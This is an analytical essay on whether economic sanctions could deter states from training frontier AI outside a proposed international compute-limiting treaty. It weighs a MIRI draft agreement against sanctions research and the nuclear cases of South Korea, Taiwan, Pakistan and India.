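# Whether sanctions could deter a state from building frontier AI outside an international regime

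## The regime, the outside state and what sanctions could do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which companies train on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Since 2023 several groups of researchers have proposed that governments agree to limit that training. This would create a regime, an international agreement that restricts frontier AI development and is enforced by its member states. Any such regime needs a way to deal with an outside state, one that develops frontier AI without joining or after leaving. The proposals commonly rely on sanctions for this, the economic penalties (trade bans, asset freezes, aid cut-offs) that governments have long used against states seeking nuclear weapons.

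Fear of losing control of AI drives most of these proposals. An automated training process determines a model's behaviour by setting hundreds of billions of numerical weights, and nobody can say with certainty why a model made a given choice. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers who continue this way may well build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) before they know how to give it safe goals, and that human extinction would be a plausible result. Many researchers are less worried. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, fewer than half of respondents from the leading AI conferences (38%) put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms people at all tasks. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements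 to Limit Frontier AI* that broad restrictions would block AI's benefits along with its risks, and so under most proposals they would eventually end.

A single state outside the regime could defeat it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting the bomb, but it still has a fair reputation because many more states could have done so. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence treaty could not tolerate even one such failure, since a single uncontrolled system anywhere would endanger every country. The leaders' head start would not last either. Scher and colleagues guess that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that developers elsewhere would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up if the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause in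 other countries.

An outside project could break the regime even if it failed. The draft by Scher and colleagues came from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. The team describes a state that expects to reach superintelligence before anyone can intervene and decides to "dash for the finish line". Other governments with chips, unsure whether they could stop that state, might then quit the agreement and race too.

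### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues wrote out a full treaty text, fifteen articles with a commentary on each, and they are unusually explicit about enforcement. Their coalition starts with the United States and China, the only initial members of its Executive Council, and other states join later. (A rival proposal would have a coalition of middle powers take the lead.)

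The limit applies to compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models, because chips are easier to count than ideas. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and total FLOP measures the size of a training run. The H100-equivalent measures how fast hardware can perform these operations. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, a chip from the American firm Nvidia that performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision.

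Members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23. Developers would have to report permitted runs above 10^22 beforehand, use only approved techniques and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The ceiling is deliberately below the frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24.

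Outside monitored sites nobody could keep a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The figures fit together. Sixteen H100s, at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. That fit would not survive continued research, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall threefold each year. After four years at that pace, a job that once took those sixteen chips two years would take about nine days. Members would therefore restrict AI research as well, but an outside state would have promised nothing of the kind. (The MIRI team reckons that a state short of chips would need many years to cancel the coalition's advantage through better algorithms.)

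The coalition would first withhold hardware from non-members. It would review their requests for AI chips, or for the machines that make them, with a presumption of denial. A handful of companies supply nearly all of both, so the drafters expect this to hold most states back. The coalition would also offer inducements, which are benefits given in return for compliance. Members would get chips under supervision, use of the coalition's clusters for permitted work and, if they are poor, technical help.

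If a state continued anyway, members would escalate in steps. They would begin with economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Only then would they turn to what the drafters call protective actions: cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters and, at the extreme, military strikes that destroy AI hardware. But this order holds only "outside of emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A state rushing to build superintelligence would be such an emergency, so members might skip sanctions in the case that worries the drafters most.

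The Executive Council would call for sanctions on a member that broke the rules, but it acts by consensus. As the articles stand, the United States and China could therefore each block a call for sanctions against itself, although other members could still act on their own. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the council fifteen seats and had it decide mostly by majority.

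It is hard to tell how much the drafters expect sanctions to achieve. In their post on non-members, the MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can deal with states that pursue a dangerous technology. In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues concede that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They would require a departing state to give twelve months' notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters before leaving, which would be a much stronger safeguard if the state complied.

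No such regime exists. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will was missing, and a year later it still is. The American president turned down global rules in November 2026 while his Chinese counterpart asked for cooperation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two countries have begun a dialogue on superintelligence to share testing methods and open a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue does not limit training, but it resembles the early steps on the path to adoption in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), where officials set up secure channels well before anyone negotiates a cap.

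### Deterrence, compellence and denial

A state or coalition that imposes sanctions is the sender, and the state it sanctions is the target. Senders have had different aims, and a sanction that serves one aim can be useless for another.

Deterrence means preventing a state from starting something by threatening a penalty. Suppose the coalition announced that any state that started building an unmonitored AI data centre would lose access to members' markets. If a government quietly dropped its plans in response, the threat would have deterred it, though outsiders might never know.

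Compellence means making a state stop or reverse something it has already begun. For example, if a state outside the regime is already running a data centre to build frontier AI, members could freeze its foreign reserves until it switches the chips off. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because the state has already spent the money and has to back down in public.

Denial makes the project slower, more expensive or impossible by withholding what it needs, without trying to change what the target wants. If nobody will sell the government any chips, for example, its data centre stays empty.

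Export controls, which forbid or license the sale of particular goods or technology abroad, work mainly by denial. They can succeed without changing the buyer's mind, whereas sanctions mostly aim to change it. The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, while Western governments used export controls during the Cold War, when they agreed through a committee called CoCom to restrict semiconductor sales to the Communist bloc. In practice the two overlap, since a general trade ban also cuts off parts and a refused licence can serve as a punishment. Denial can also deter, because a government that expects to fail may not start. Scher and colleagues rely on this effect when they propose gathering chips into known sites that other states could disable.

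### The calculation a state would make

Picture a government deciding whether to build frontier AI in defiance of the regime. Leaving aside the price of the project itself, it goes ahead when

p × V > q × C

Here V is the value the target puts on success, and p is the chance it sees of succeeding. C is the harm that sanctions would do to it, and q is the chance that senders impose them and keep them in place. All four are the target's own estimates, so q is low if the coalition looks unlikely to hold together, even if its members are privately determined. The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars.

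| Situation | V | p | p × V | C | q | q × C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest prize | 100 | 50% | 50 | 150 | 50% | 75 | holds back |
| Modest prize, doubtful senders | 100 | 50% | 50 | 150 | 20% | 30 | goes ahead |
| Modest prize, data centre already built | 100 | 80% | 80 | 150 | 50% | 75 | goes ahead |
| Decisive prize, certain sanctions | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 150 | 100% | 150 | goes ahead |
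| Decisive prize, certain sanctions ten times as harsh | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 1,500 | 100% | 1,500 | goes ahead |
| Decisive prize, certain sanctions, chips denied | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 150 | 100% | 150 | holds back |

If the prize is modest, say a domestic AI industry worth $100 billion, sanctions can deter the state from building. The government holds back as long as it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the sanctioning states will follow through, so the same threat fails if that chance drops to 20%. The threat also fails if it comes after construction has raised the project's odds of success, which is why compellence is difficult.

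The $10 trillion represents a prize that the government thinks will permanently settle its security and its place in the world. If it has an even chance of winning that prize, sanctions that are sure to come would have to do more than $5 trillion of damage to deter it, which exceeds the yearly output of almost any country. No sender can count on inflicting that much. The coalition can still lower p, the project's chance of success, but it has to lower it a long way. At $150 billion of certain sanctions, the government goes ahead unless p falls below 1.5%, so slowing the project a little achieves nothing. Sanctions no longer deter on their own, but harsher ones still help because they raise this break-even point (to 15% at $1.5 trillion) and so reduce how much denial has to accomplish.

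If anything, the formula overstates how well sanctions deter. It counts their cost whether the state wins or loses, but a government that believes in a decisive prize may also believe that, once it has won, other states will drop their sanctions or become unable to maintain them. It would then count the cost only if it failed, which at even odds halves the expected cost. Speed also weakens deterrence. Finke cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, according to which the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and penalties that take years to hurt matter little to a government that expects to win or lose sooner.

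That leaves V, on which Scher and colleagues rest much of their hope. A leader who accepted their view of superintelligence would put its value far below zero and would not need to be threatened. Such persuasion might work, but sanctions don't provide it, and a government convinced that a rival is about to win will raise its estimate of V.

Nearly all the evidence on how such bets turn out comes from nuclear programs, and how far it carries over to AI depends on how the two compare in four respects. The first is cost, which the formula leaves out but which determines how many states could try. The second is dependence on imported parts, which affects p because a coalition can withhold only what the target cannot make. The third is civilian use, which raises V because a frontier model can earn money as well as give a state power, and lowers q because the senders' own companies lose business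 when trade stops. The fourth is the size of the target's economy, which affects both terms on the right-hand side because a large economy can absorb more harm and retaliate against the senders. For great powers inside an agreement whose members cannot switch off one another's chips, Finke expects "only minor material factors" to hold them to it, and looks instead to the damage to their reputations.

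## What studies of many sanctions cases find

For more than forty years, scholars have been counting how often sanctions work, and they still disagree about what to count. The best-known study, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), covers 174 cases from 1914 to 2000 and scores them as 204 episodes, because some cases had several targets or phases.

Each sanctions episode received two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender achieved its aim and one for how much sanctions contributed. The scores were multiplied, and a product of 9 or more counted as a success. A case therefore passed if the aim was partly achieved and sanctions made a modest contribution (3 × 3). On this generous scale, sanctions succeeded about a third of the time, and more often when the sender asked for little.

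| What the sender wanted | Episodes | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest change, such as freeing a prisoner | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| A change of regime, or democracy | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| An end to a minor military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| A weaker military | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Some other major change of policy | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| All | 204 | 70 | 34% |

A demand to give up frontier AI would be ambitious. The closest parallels are nuclear programs, which Hufbauer and colleagues group with the two world wars in the category of military strength. They credit sanctions with helping to stop South Korea, Taiwan, Libya and Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. They count India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran as failures, although they think denying those four countries key parts delayed them by years. They also think sanctions could no longer coerce leaders who had made getting nuclear weapons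 an overriding goal.

Sanctions succeeded more often against friendly states than hostile ones. Senders seeking regime change succeeded in 46% of cases where their relations with the target had been cordial and in 15% where they had been hostile. Higher costs to the target also improved the odds of success. International cooperation made no clear difference across the whole sample, but among senders with major demands, those that succeeded had more cooperation than those that failed. Hufbauer and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect that disrupting a modest amount of trade would do much to curb a major power's military ambitions.

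### Pape's recount

The previous edition, from 1990, claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined all 40 and accepted five. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of what the sender demanded, the concession came after the sender had threatened or applied sanctions, and there was no more credible explanation for it.

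Pape attributed 18 of the 40 cases to force rather than sanctions: six military defeats, seven retreats under military threat and five foreign-backed coups or assassinations. One of these was the League of Nations' dispute with Greece in 1925, in which the League's council rejected sanctions and sent a naval force instead. In eight more cases, the target had conceded nothing important. Another six were commercial disputes, mostly over compensation for seized property, and in three the evidence was inconclusive.

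Three of the five remaining successes concerned what Pape calls trivial issues, such as where Canada kept its embassy in Israel. Another was South Korea's decision to cancel a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, which Pape accepted as a success because there was no firm evidence for any other explanation. Pape also cut the total number of cases to 85 by removing duplicates and cases that were really wars, trade disputes or embargoes on strategic goods. That left a success rate of 6%.

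Kimberly Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that they had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome and never claimed that sanctions caused it. Pape (1998), in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*, defended his original findings. Much of this dispute depends on which question a reader wants answered. A coalition that keeps force in reserve, as Scher and colleagues propose, would want to know whether sanctions help when combined with other measures. Pape's count is more relevant if the coalition hopes that sanctions will let it avoid using force.

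Pape's 6% success rate, though, measures how often sanctions compel a state to change its policy. He left out strategic embargoes because they aim to hold back a rival's weapons whatever the rival decides, which is denial rather than coercion. The rate is therefore no evidence that export controls fail.

The two sides also disagree about whether targets that suffer larger economic losses are more willing to concede. Pape found no significant link and pointed to Iraq, which lost 48% of its output for more than five years without giving in. Hufbauer and colleagues found a link, but they had excluded Iraq from the calculation as an outlier. In the eight cases that Pape accepted as successes or could not rule out, success came after 14 months on average, far longer than the fastest builders need for a frontier data centre.

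Pape suggested that sanctions should work best on minor issues that do not affect a country's territory, security or wealth, or its rulers' hold on power. Frontier AI affects at least two of these.

Some sanctions were never serious attempts at coercion. A co-author of the Hufbauer study recalls in Cato Unbound that President Reagan imposed symbolic sanctions on the Soviet Union after it shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, and that informed officials hardly expected them to change Soviet policy. The scoring doesn't count satisfying the public at home as success, so such sanctions lower the success rate.

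Larger collections of cases have found similar success rates. The Global Sanctions Data Base, which begins in 1950, also puts success at about a third on average. The political scientists Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi made a more important change by including threats that senders never had to carry out in their 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. Hufbauer and colleagues had only 11 cases that ended with a threat.

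### The selection effect

Threats matter because the states that are sanctioned are not a representative sample of the states that sanctions could influence. The political scientist Daniel Drezner made this argument in a 2003 article, *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, and several others have developed versions of it.

Some governments that want a forbidden program never begin it because they expect sanctions to cost them more than the program is worth. Others begin because they doubt that anyone will act, then stop when other states directly threaten them with sanctions. The governments that are eventually sanctioned have already considered the cost and decided to accept it, so most of them will not give in.

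The ten states below are invented. Each wants a program and continues it as long as the program's value is higher than the cost the state expects from sanctions.

| State | Value of program | Expected cost at the outset | Expected cost after a direct threat | Cost once sanctions begin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | – | – | never starts |
| B | 30 | 80 | – | – | never starts |
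| C | 40 | 70 | – | – | never starts |
| D | 50 | 90 | – | – | never starts |
| E | 50 | 55 | – | – | never starts |
| F | 60 | 30 | 80 | – | stops at the threat |
| G | 70 | 40 | 90 | – | stops at the threat |
| H | 80 | 40 | 60 | 100 | stops under sanctions |
| I | 90 | 20 | 20 | 30 | continues |
| J | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | continues |

Sanctions, or the fear of them, stopped eight of the ten states. But a researcher who studies only imposed sanctions counts just H, I and J, and reports one success in three. Including threats adds F and G and raises the rate to three in five. Both counts omit States A to E, which were deterred before they did anything that anyone could record.

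In real cases, nobody knows whether countries like A to E wanted a nuclear weapons program. Without a test that could show the argument to be wrong, one could credit sanctions with deterring every country that has never built a bomb, even those that never wanted one.

### Miller's study of nuclear programs

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, used a change in American law as such a test. Before the mid-1970s, the United States rarely punished countries for seeking nuclear weapons. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Congress began to require penalties, starting with the Symington Amendment of 1976, which cut off economic and military aid to countries that traded in uranium enrichment technology without international safeguards. Presidents could still waive the penalties, but they now had to justify doing so.

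In the earlier formula, the laws made sanctions more likely (a higher q), while the harm sanctions would do (C) depended on how much a country needed the United States. If threats deter, countries that relied heavily on the United States should no longer have started nuclear programs after the law changed. Countries that did not rely on it had less reason to stop, so the sanctions actually imposed would fall on them and should mostly have failed, because these countries had little to lose.

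Miller tested this using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Miller measured dependence by both economic and security ties. In the book that grew out of this research, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), Miller counted trade with the United States, American economic and military aid, and American troops in the country.

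The results fit the prediction. Since the late 1970s, dependent countries have been less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and the states that did pursue them were insulated and inward-looking. Sanctions against programs already under way mostly failed. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a published debate about the book, reports three successes in 22 cases, or about 14%.

Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers there, explains that the figure is not zero because governments can misjudge the risk. A government may think sanctions unlikely, as South Korea and Taiwan could when they began their programs before the American laws were passed. Or it may expect penalties only from the United States and then face a broad coalition. Fuhrmann thinks this helps explain why Iraq, and Iran for a time, backed down.

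### What else could explain the decline

According to a Brown University profile of Nicholas Miller, nearly a dozen countries started nuclear programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. With so few cases, different decisions by a few governments would have changed the pattern. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the debate that Saunders and colleagues published, adds that Miller mostly infers what governments believed from what they did. Taiwan, for instance, may have believed the American threats but carried on because it expected America to abandon it anyway or thought it could keep the work secret. Miller agreed that his book needed more evidence from inside those governments and blamed closed archives and language barriers.

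The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a rival explanation. It came into force in 1970, so close to the American laws that their effects are hard to separate statistically. Miller found that ratifying the treaty and depending on the United States each lowered the odds that a country would seek the bomb. He also noted that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programs between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty existed but the laws did not. This is some evidence against the treaty explanation, but those six years were a weak test because several of the countries that worried Washington had not yet ratified the treaty.

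Another possible explanation is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agreed in the mid-1970s to restrict sales of nuclear technology. Macdonald notes that this happened at about the same time as the new laws. Miller doubts that export controls achieve much unless sanctions back them up. He also thinks that, because the Soviet Union belonged to the group too, export controls don't explain why only countries firmly aligned with the United States stopped starting nuclear programs.

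Alliances are harder to rule out as an explanation. The United States also used defence commitments, arms transfers and troop deployments to keep countries from going nuclear (Bell 2023). American troops make a country vulnerable to American threats, but they also protect it, so it has less need of a bomb. Miller's measure of dependence therefore captures some of both effects. The timing supports Miller's argument, since South Korea had American protection well before 1976 and started a program anyway. That does not settle the question, because threatening to remove a country's protection is a much stronger sanction than a trade ban, and few members of an AI regime could make that threat.

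Jayita Sarkar, the most sceptical of the reviewers, doubts that the policy was consistent enough to deserve much credit. President Carter waived restrictions to send India nuclear fuel, and the United States overlooked Pakistan's program while it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Miller conceded that enforcement was uneven but still saw a large change from the years before 1964, when the United States had considered helping France build nuclear weapons. Andrew Coe accepts that American sanctions worked but thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. He argues that each superpower held back its own friends because otherwise the other would have let its friends go ahead. If so, much of the nuclear record is due to cooperation between two rivals, and Scher and colleagues would need similar cooperation between the United States and China.

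On balance the evidence supports a limited claim: a believable threat probably kept some dependent countries from starting. It does not show how many.

### A threat needs a promise

Miller has since become less confident that such threats will keep working. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the think tank CNAS, he argues that a target must also believe it can avoid sanctions by complying. Iraq dismantled its weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, yet the sanctions stayed and the United States later invaded. Libya gave up its program in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its leader. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran even though Iran was complying with its nuclear agreement.

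The formula in the previous section assumed that a state which complies would not be sanctioned. If it might be sanctioned anyway, only the extra risk that comes from building deters it. The government with a modest prize held back because it expected to gain 50 from building and lose 75 (an even chance of losing 150). If it also sees a 40% chance of sanctions when it complies, it expects to lose 60 even without building. Building then adds only 15 to its expected loss, which is less than the gain of 50, so it goes ahead.

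Miller recommends involving Congress in deals early so that later politicians are less likely to undo them, making sanctions relief prompt and substantial, and putting the weapons program ahead of other disputes. An AI coalition would face the same problem if its members also sanctioned the target over trade, territory or human rights.

### When the programs already exist

Congress wrote its penalties before most countries had begun a nuclear program. An AI regime would start after American and Chinese companies had begun training frontier models, but it could still set penalties in advance for countries that have not started, as Congress did. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead leaves penalties to a council's consensus.

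Three successes in 22 cases may understate how well sanctions would work against a country with an AI program already under way. Many of those cases involved governments that had started their programs despite a known threat of sanctions. No state has yet faced such a threat for exceeding a global limit on AI training, so the states now developing AI include some that it might have deterred. In this respect they are more like South Korea and Taiwan than North Korea. In a doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) concludes from Taiwan and Pakistan that a credible threat can stop an existing program if the country had underestimated the risk of sanctions and depends on the state that threatens it. Almost any country whose AI program predates the regime would meet the first condition, but a great power that can do without the coalition's trade and protection would not meet the second.

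## South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan and India: American threats against nuclear programs

American efforts to keep South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan and India from getting nuclear weapons show that a state can meet one of Miller's two conditions, dependence and a believable threat, without meeting the other. South Korea and Taiwan met both and gave up their weapons programs, although the United States barely had to carry out its threats. Pakistan and India built the bomb and kept their weapons, and Washington later lifted most of its penalties.

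### South Korea

Park Chung Hee, the general who took power in South Korea in 1961, started a secret nuclear weapons program in the early 1970s. He doubted that the United States would keep defending his country, because President Nixon had just withdrawn 20,000 of the 63,000 American soldiers there over Park's objections. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) presents the declassified American records, including a secret report that Park had told Korean journalists he wanted atomic bombs by 1977.

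Park needed plutonium, which forms in a reactor's fuel and has to be chemically separated from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. He arranged to buy a small reprocessing plant from France, which his officials described as a training laboratory. In October 1975 an American official pointed out to the South Korean ambassador that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted work, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs. The ambassador admitted that the point was "devastating".

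Few governments had more to lose from a quarrel with Washington than South Korea's. About 43,000 American soldiers remained in the country, and the United States bought roughly 30% of its exports. Park also wanted nuclear power, and an American company was building the country's first power reactor. The second, Kori-2, needed American finance. A declassified paper at the National Security Archive lists a $132 million loan and $117 million in credits and guarantees. Losing this finance would have disrupted the country's electricity plans, but the total was only about 1% of South Korea's yearly output, so the wider economy would not have suffered much.

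South Korea at first refused to cancel the plant. Its acting foreign minister turned down the Americans twice between August and October 1975, and Korean officials asked why Washington did not object to the much larger plant that Japan was buying from France. In *Korean Reprocessing*, a secret memo to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, senior State Department officials Habib and Lord (1975) suspected that Seoul thought Washington was bluffing, and proposed to spell out the consequences. If Park went ahead, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for the Kori-2 money and refuse permission to reprocess American fuel, and future nuclear cooperation might suffer too. They ruled out breaking existing fuel contracts or threatening the alliance.

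Congress made the threat to withhold the loan believable. According to a 1975 State Department cable, two of its members had already agreed to postpone hearings on the loan, and by November the responsible committees had warned that they would probably reject it unless Seoul cancelled the plant. President Ford therefore could not simply give in and provide the money.

Washington also dealt with the other suppliers. Habib and Lord worried that American leverage would shrink if Park could buy reactors elsewhere, and French companies were already discussing a sale. Canada postponed signing its own reactor deal with South Korea after seeing American intelligence, according to *The Failed Plan* (Han 2023). France did not break its contract for the reprocessing plant, but it agreed not to obstruct Washington. A French official had earlier told the Americans that France would accept a cancellation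 if the French company recovered its costs.

The American ambassador delivered the threats to South Korea's prime minister on 9 December. That month Seoul asked for "concrete information" about the nuclear help it might get for cancelling the French contract, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023), and Park put the contract on hold. In January American experts offered help with reactor design, fuel manufacture and safety if Seoul cancelled first. Seoul cancelled on 29 January 1976, five months after the first formal request and before Congress had passed the Symington Amendment.

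Park's weapons program outlasted the French contract by almost a year. According to a CIA report summarised in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, he suspended the program in December 1976 under immense American pressure. The United States kept its side of the bargain, and by 1979 its export bank was considering finance for two more Korean reactors (Nautilus Institute, *Loan Application for Korea Nuclear Units 7&8*, 2012).

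### Taiwan

Taiwan had even fewer alternatives. In the mid-1970s the United States bought more than a third of its exports, had a treaty to defend it against China, and supplied the reactors and fuel for its nuclear power stations. Fewer than thirty governments still recognised it.

American analysts concluded in 1972 that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to build and test a nuclear device. Taiwan had just bought a Canadian research reactor of the same model that later produced the plutonium for India's first test. But the analysts doubted that Taiwan would go on to build weapons, because it depended on the United States for its security. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) contains their estimate and the record of the confrontations that followed.

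In September 1976, after an American protest, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that Taiwan would stop all work on reprocessing. Within four months Washington learned that Taiwan's nuclear research institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology. An inspector then found an opening in the reactor's fuel pond that international safeguards did not cover, through which someone could have removed fuel unnoticed. In March 1977 the State Department responded with much harsher demands, telling Taiwan to suspend operation of the reactor, send its plutonium to the United States and drop any work that Washington thought useful for a bomb. Chiang gave in the next month.

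In 1978 American inspectors suspected that Taiwan had a secret project to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb, and Chiang had to make another promise. He complained that the United States treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

Taiwan began preparing to separate plutonium again in the 1980s. Washington learned of this from Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the nuclear institute's deputy director and a CIA informant. Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* reports that Chang defected in January 1988. Soon afterwards, American officials found a shielded laboratory that broke Taiwan's earlier promises. They made Taiwan dismantle it and shut down the research reactor. Burr notes that Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there.

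Taiwan stopped the nuclear work that the Americans discovered, but some of its officials and scientists still wanted to be able to build a bomb. American pressure therefore depended on good information. Without the inspections of the 1970s and an informant inside the institute, the United States might not have known which activities to threaten Taiwan over.

### Did American protection do the work?

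Both countries relied on the United States for defence as well as trade, so they may have stopped because they felt protected. Han discusses several scholars who take this view of South Korea. One of them, Lyong Choi, argues that Park used the program as a bargaining chip and dropped it once Washington promised continued military cooperation.

Han objects that these accounts show only that the promises and the cancellation came at about the same time. In the American records of the negotiations, Han finds no offer of military help in exchange for cancelling the plant. Records that Burr published support Han's view. In July 1975 two White House aides told Kissinger that South Korea wanted long-term nuclear guarantees that the United States could not provide. Greater reassurance therefore doesn't easily explain why Park refused in October and gave way in January. By then Washington had named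 its penalties, and Canada had delayed its reactor sale.

The alliance still mattered because Park could lose it. Habib and Lord left its loss out of their list of threats, but in August 1975 the American defence secretary had told Park that seeking nuclear weapons was the only thing that could undermine the two countries' political relationship. The CIA report says that Park ended the French negotiations to avoid friction with the United States. The journalist Don Oberdorfer later reported that in May 1976 the next defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, warned more bluntly that Washington would review all its ties with South Korea, including security, if Seoul insisted on developing nuclear weapons.

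If American protection alone had restrained Park, President Carter's plan to withdraw American ground troops should have revived the program. South Korea's foreign minister did say in June 1977 that his country could make its own decision if its security required it. But Seoul did not go back to the French plant, and Han thinks international inspections and closer American monitoring had made a weapon harder to build. The Pulitzer Center says instead that South Korea ended its official program when Carter backed away from the withdrawal. That seems to conflict with the CIA's date of December 1976, before Carter took office, although some nuclear work continued after the suspension.

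Reassurance explains Taiwan less well. The United States broke off diplomatic relations in 1979, and the defence treaty ended a year later. Taiwan then resumed secret nuclear work, which fits the idea that losing protection makes a bomb more attractive. Yet it gave in to American pressure in 1988 with no treaty in force. By the mid-1980s the United States was buying nearly half of Taiwan's exports, so Taiwan had become more economically dependent on the United States even though it had lost its formal protection. But Taiwan also needed American weapons, and the records that might show what the Reagan administration threatened were still secret when Burr wrote in 2007.

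The threat of losing American protection seems to have mattered more than the reassurance of having it in Seoul in 1975 and in Taipei in 1988. Neither case shows that an economic threat alone would have been enough.

### Pakistan

Pakistan began its nuclear program in 1972, after losing a war with India and more than half its population when Bangladesh became independent. It too tried to buy a French reprocessing plant. The United States suspended aid in 1977, and France withdrew from the contract the next year. But by then Pakistan was also pursuing uranium enrichment. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan had brought home centrifuge designs from a job in the Netherlands, and agents were buying the parts from companies across Europe.

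That trade triggered the Symington Amendment, and Carter cut off aid in April 1979. The cut had little effect on the program because American aid was small by then and China was willing to help.

In December 1979 the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan to get weapons to the Afghan resistance. Within weeks Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Pakistan's military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 the Reagan administration offered $3.2 billion over six years and agreed to sell Pakistan F-16 fighters. Congress waived the Symington Amendment for the same six years.

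Pakistan now had far more aid to lose than in 1979, but little reason to think the United States would cut it off. In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which let aid continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush certified this every year through 1989. After American agents arrested a man in 1987 for trying to buy special steel for Pakistan's centrifuges, another law required the United States to stop aid, but Reagan waived the requirement.

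The Soviet army left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify Pakistan, and the United States cut off aid worth more than $500 million a year and withheld F-16s that Pakistan had already begun paying for. By then Pakistan could assemble a bomb, and although it was willing to keep the weapon hidden, it would not give it up.

American policy did have some effect on Pakistan. Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, argue that Washington first tried to prevent Pakistan from getting the bomb and, when that failed, tried to stop it from going further, for example by testing. Pakistan did not test until India did, though it may also have waited because it could deter India without a test.

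India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. President Clinton telephoned Pakistan's prime minister repeatedly and offered aid and military equipment if Pakistan did not test, but it tested on 28 May. The Glenn Amendment, which Congress passed in 1977 and tightened in 1994, now applied to both countries. It required the president to end most aid, arms sales and government credit to a country that tested, and to oppose loans to it from bodies such as the World Bank. The president had no power to waive these penalties.

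These sanctions hurt Pakistan badly because it had little foreign currency and large debts. It came close to defaulting, and Washington began to worry that a financial collapse might leave nuclear weapons in a country that was falling apart. Before the end of 1998, the United States dropped its opposition to emergency lending by the International Monetary Fund.

The United States lifted most of its remaining nuclear sanctions on 22 September 2001. The attacks of 11 September had made Pakistan essential to the American war in Afghanistan, and within weeks Washington promised it $600 million in aid. Pakistan made no nuclear concession in return.

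### India

India depended on the United States much less. Its economy produced more than $400 billion in 1998, and American aid was a tiny fraction of that. The Glenn Amendment also blocked American credit and exports of dual-use goods. Japan, India's largest aid donor, suspended new loans, but Russia, France and Britain did not impose economic sanctions.

The Indian government replaced some of the lost finance by selling about $4 billion of bonds to Indians living abroad in August 1998. India's economy still grew by about 6% that year.

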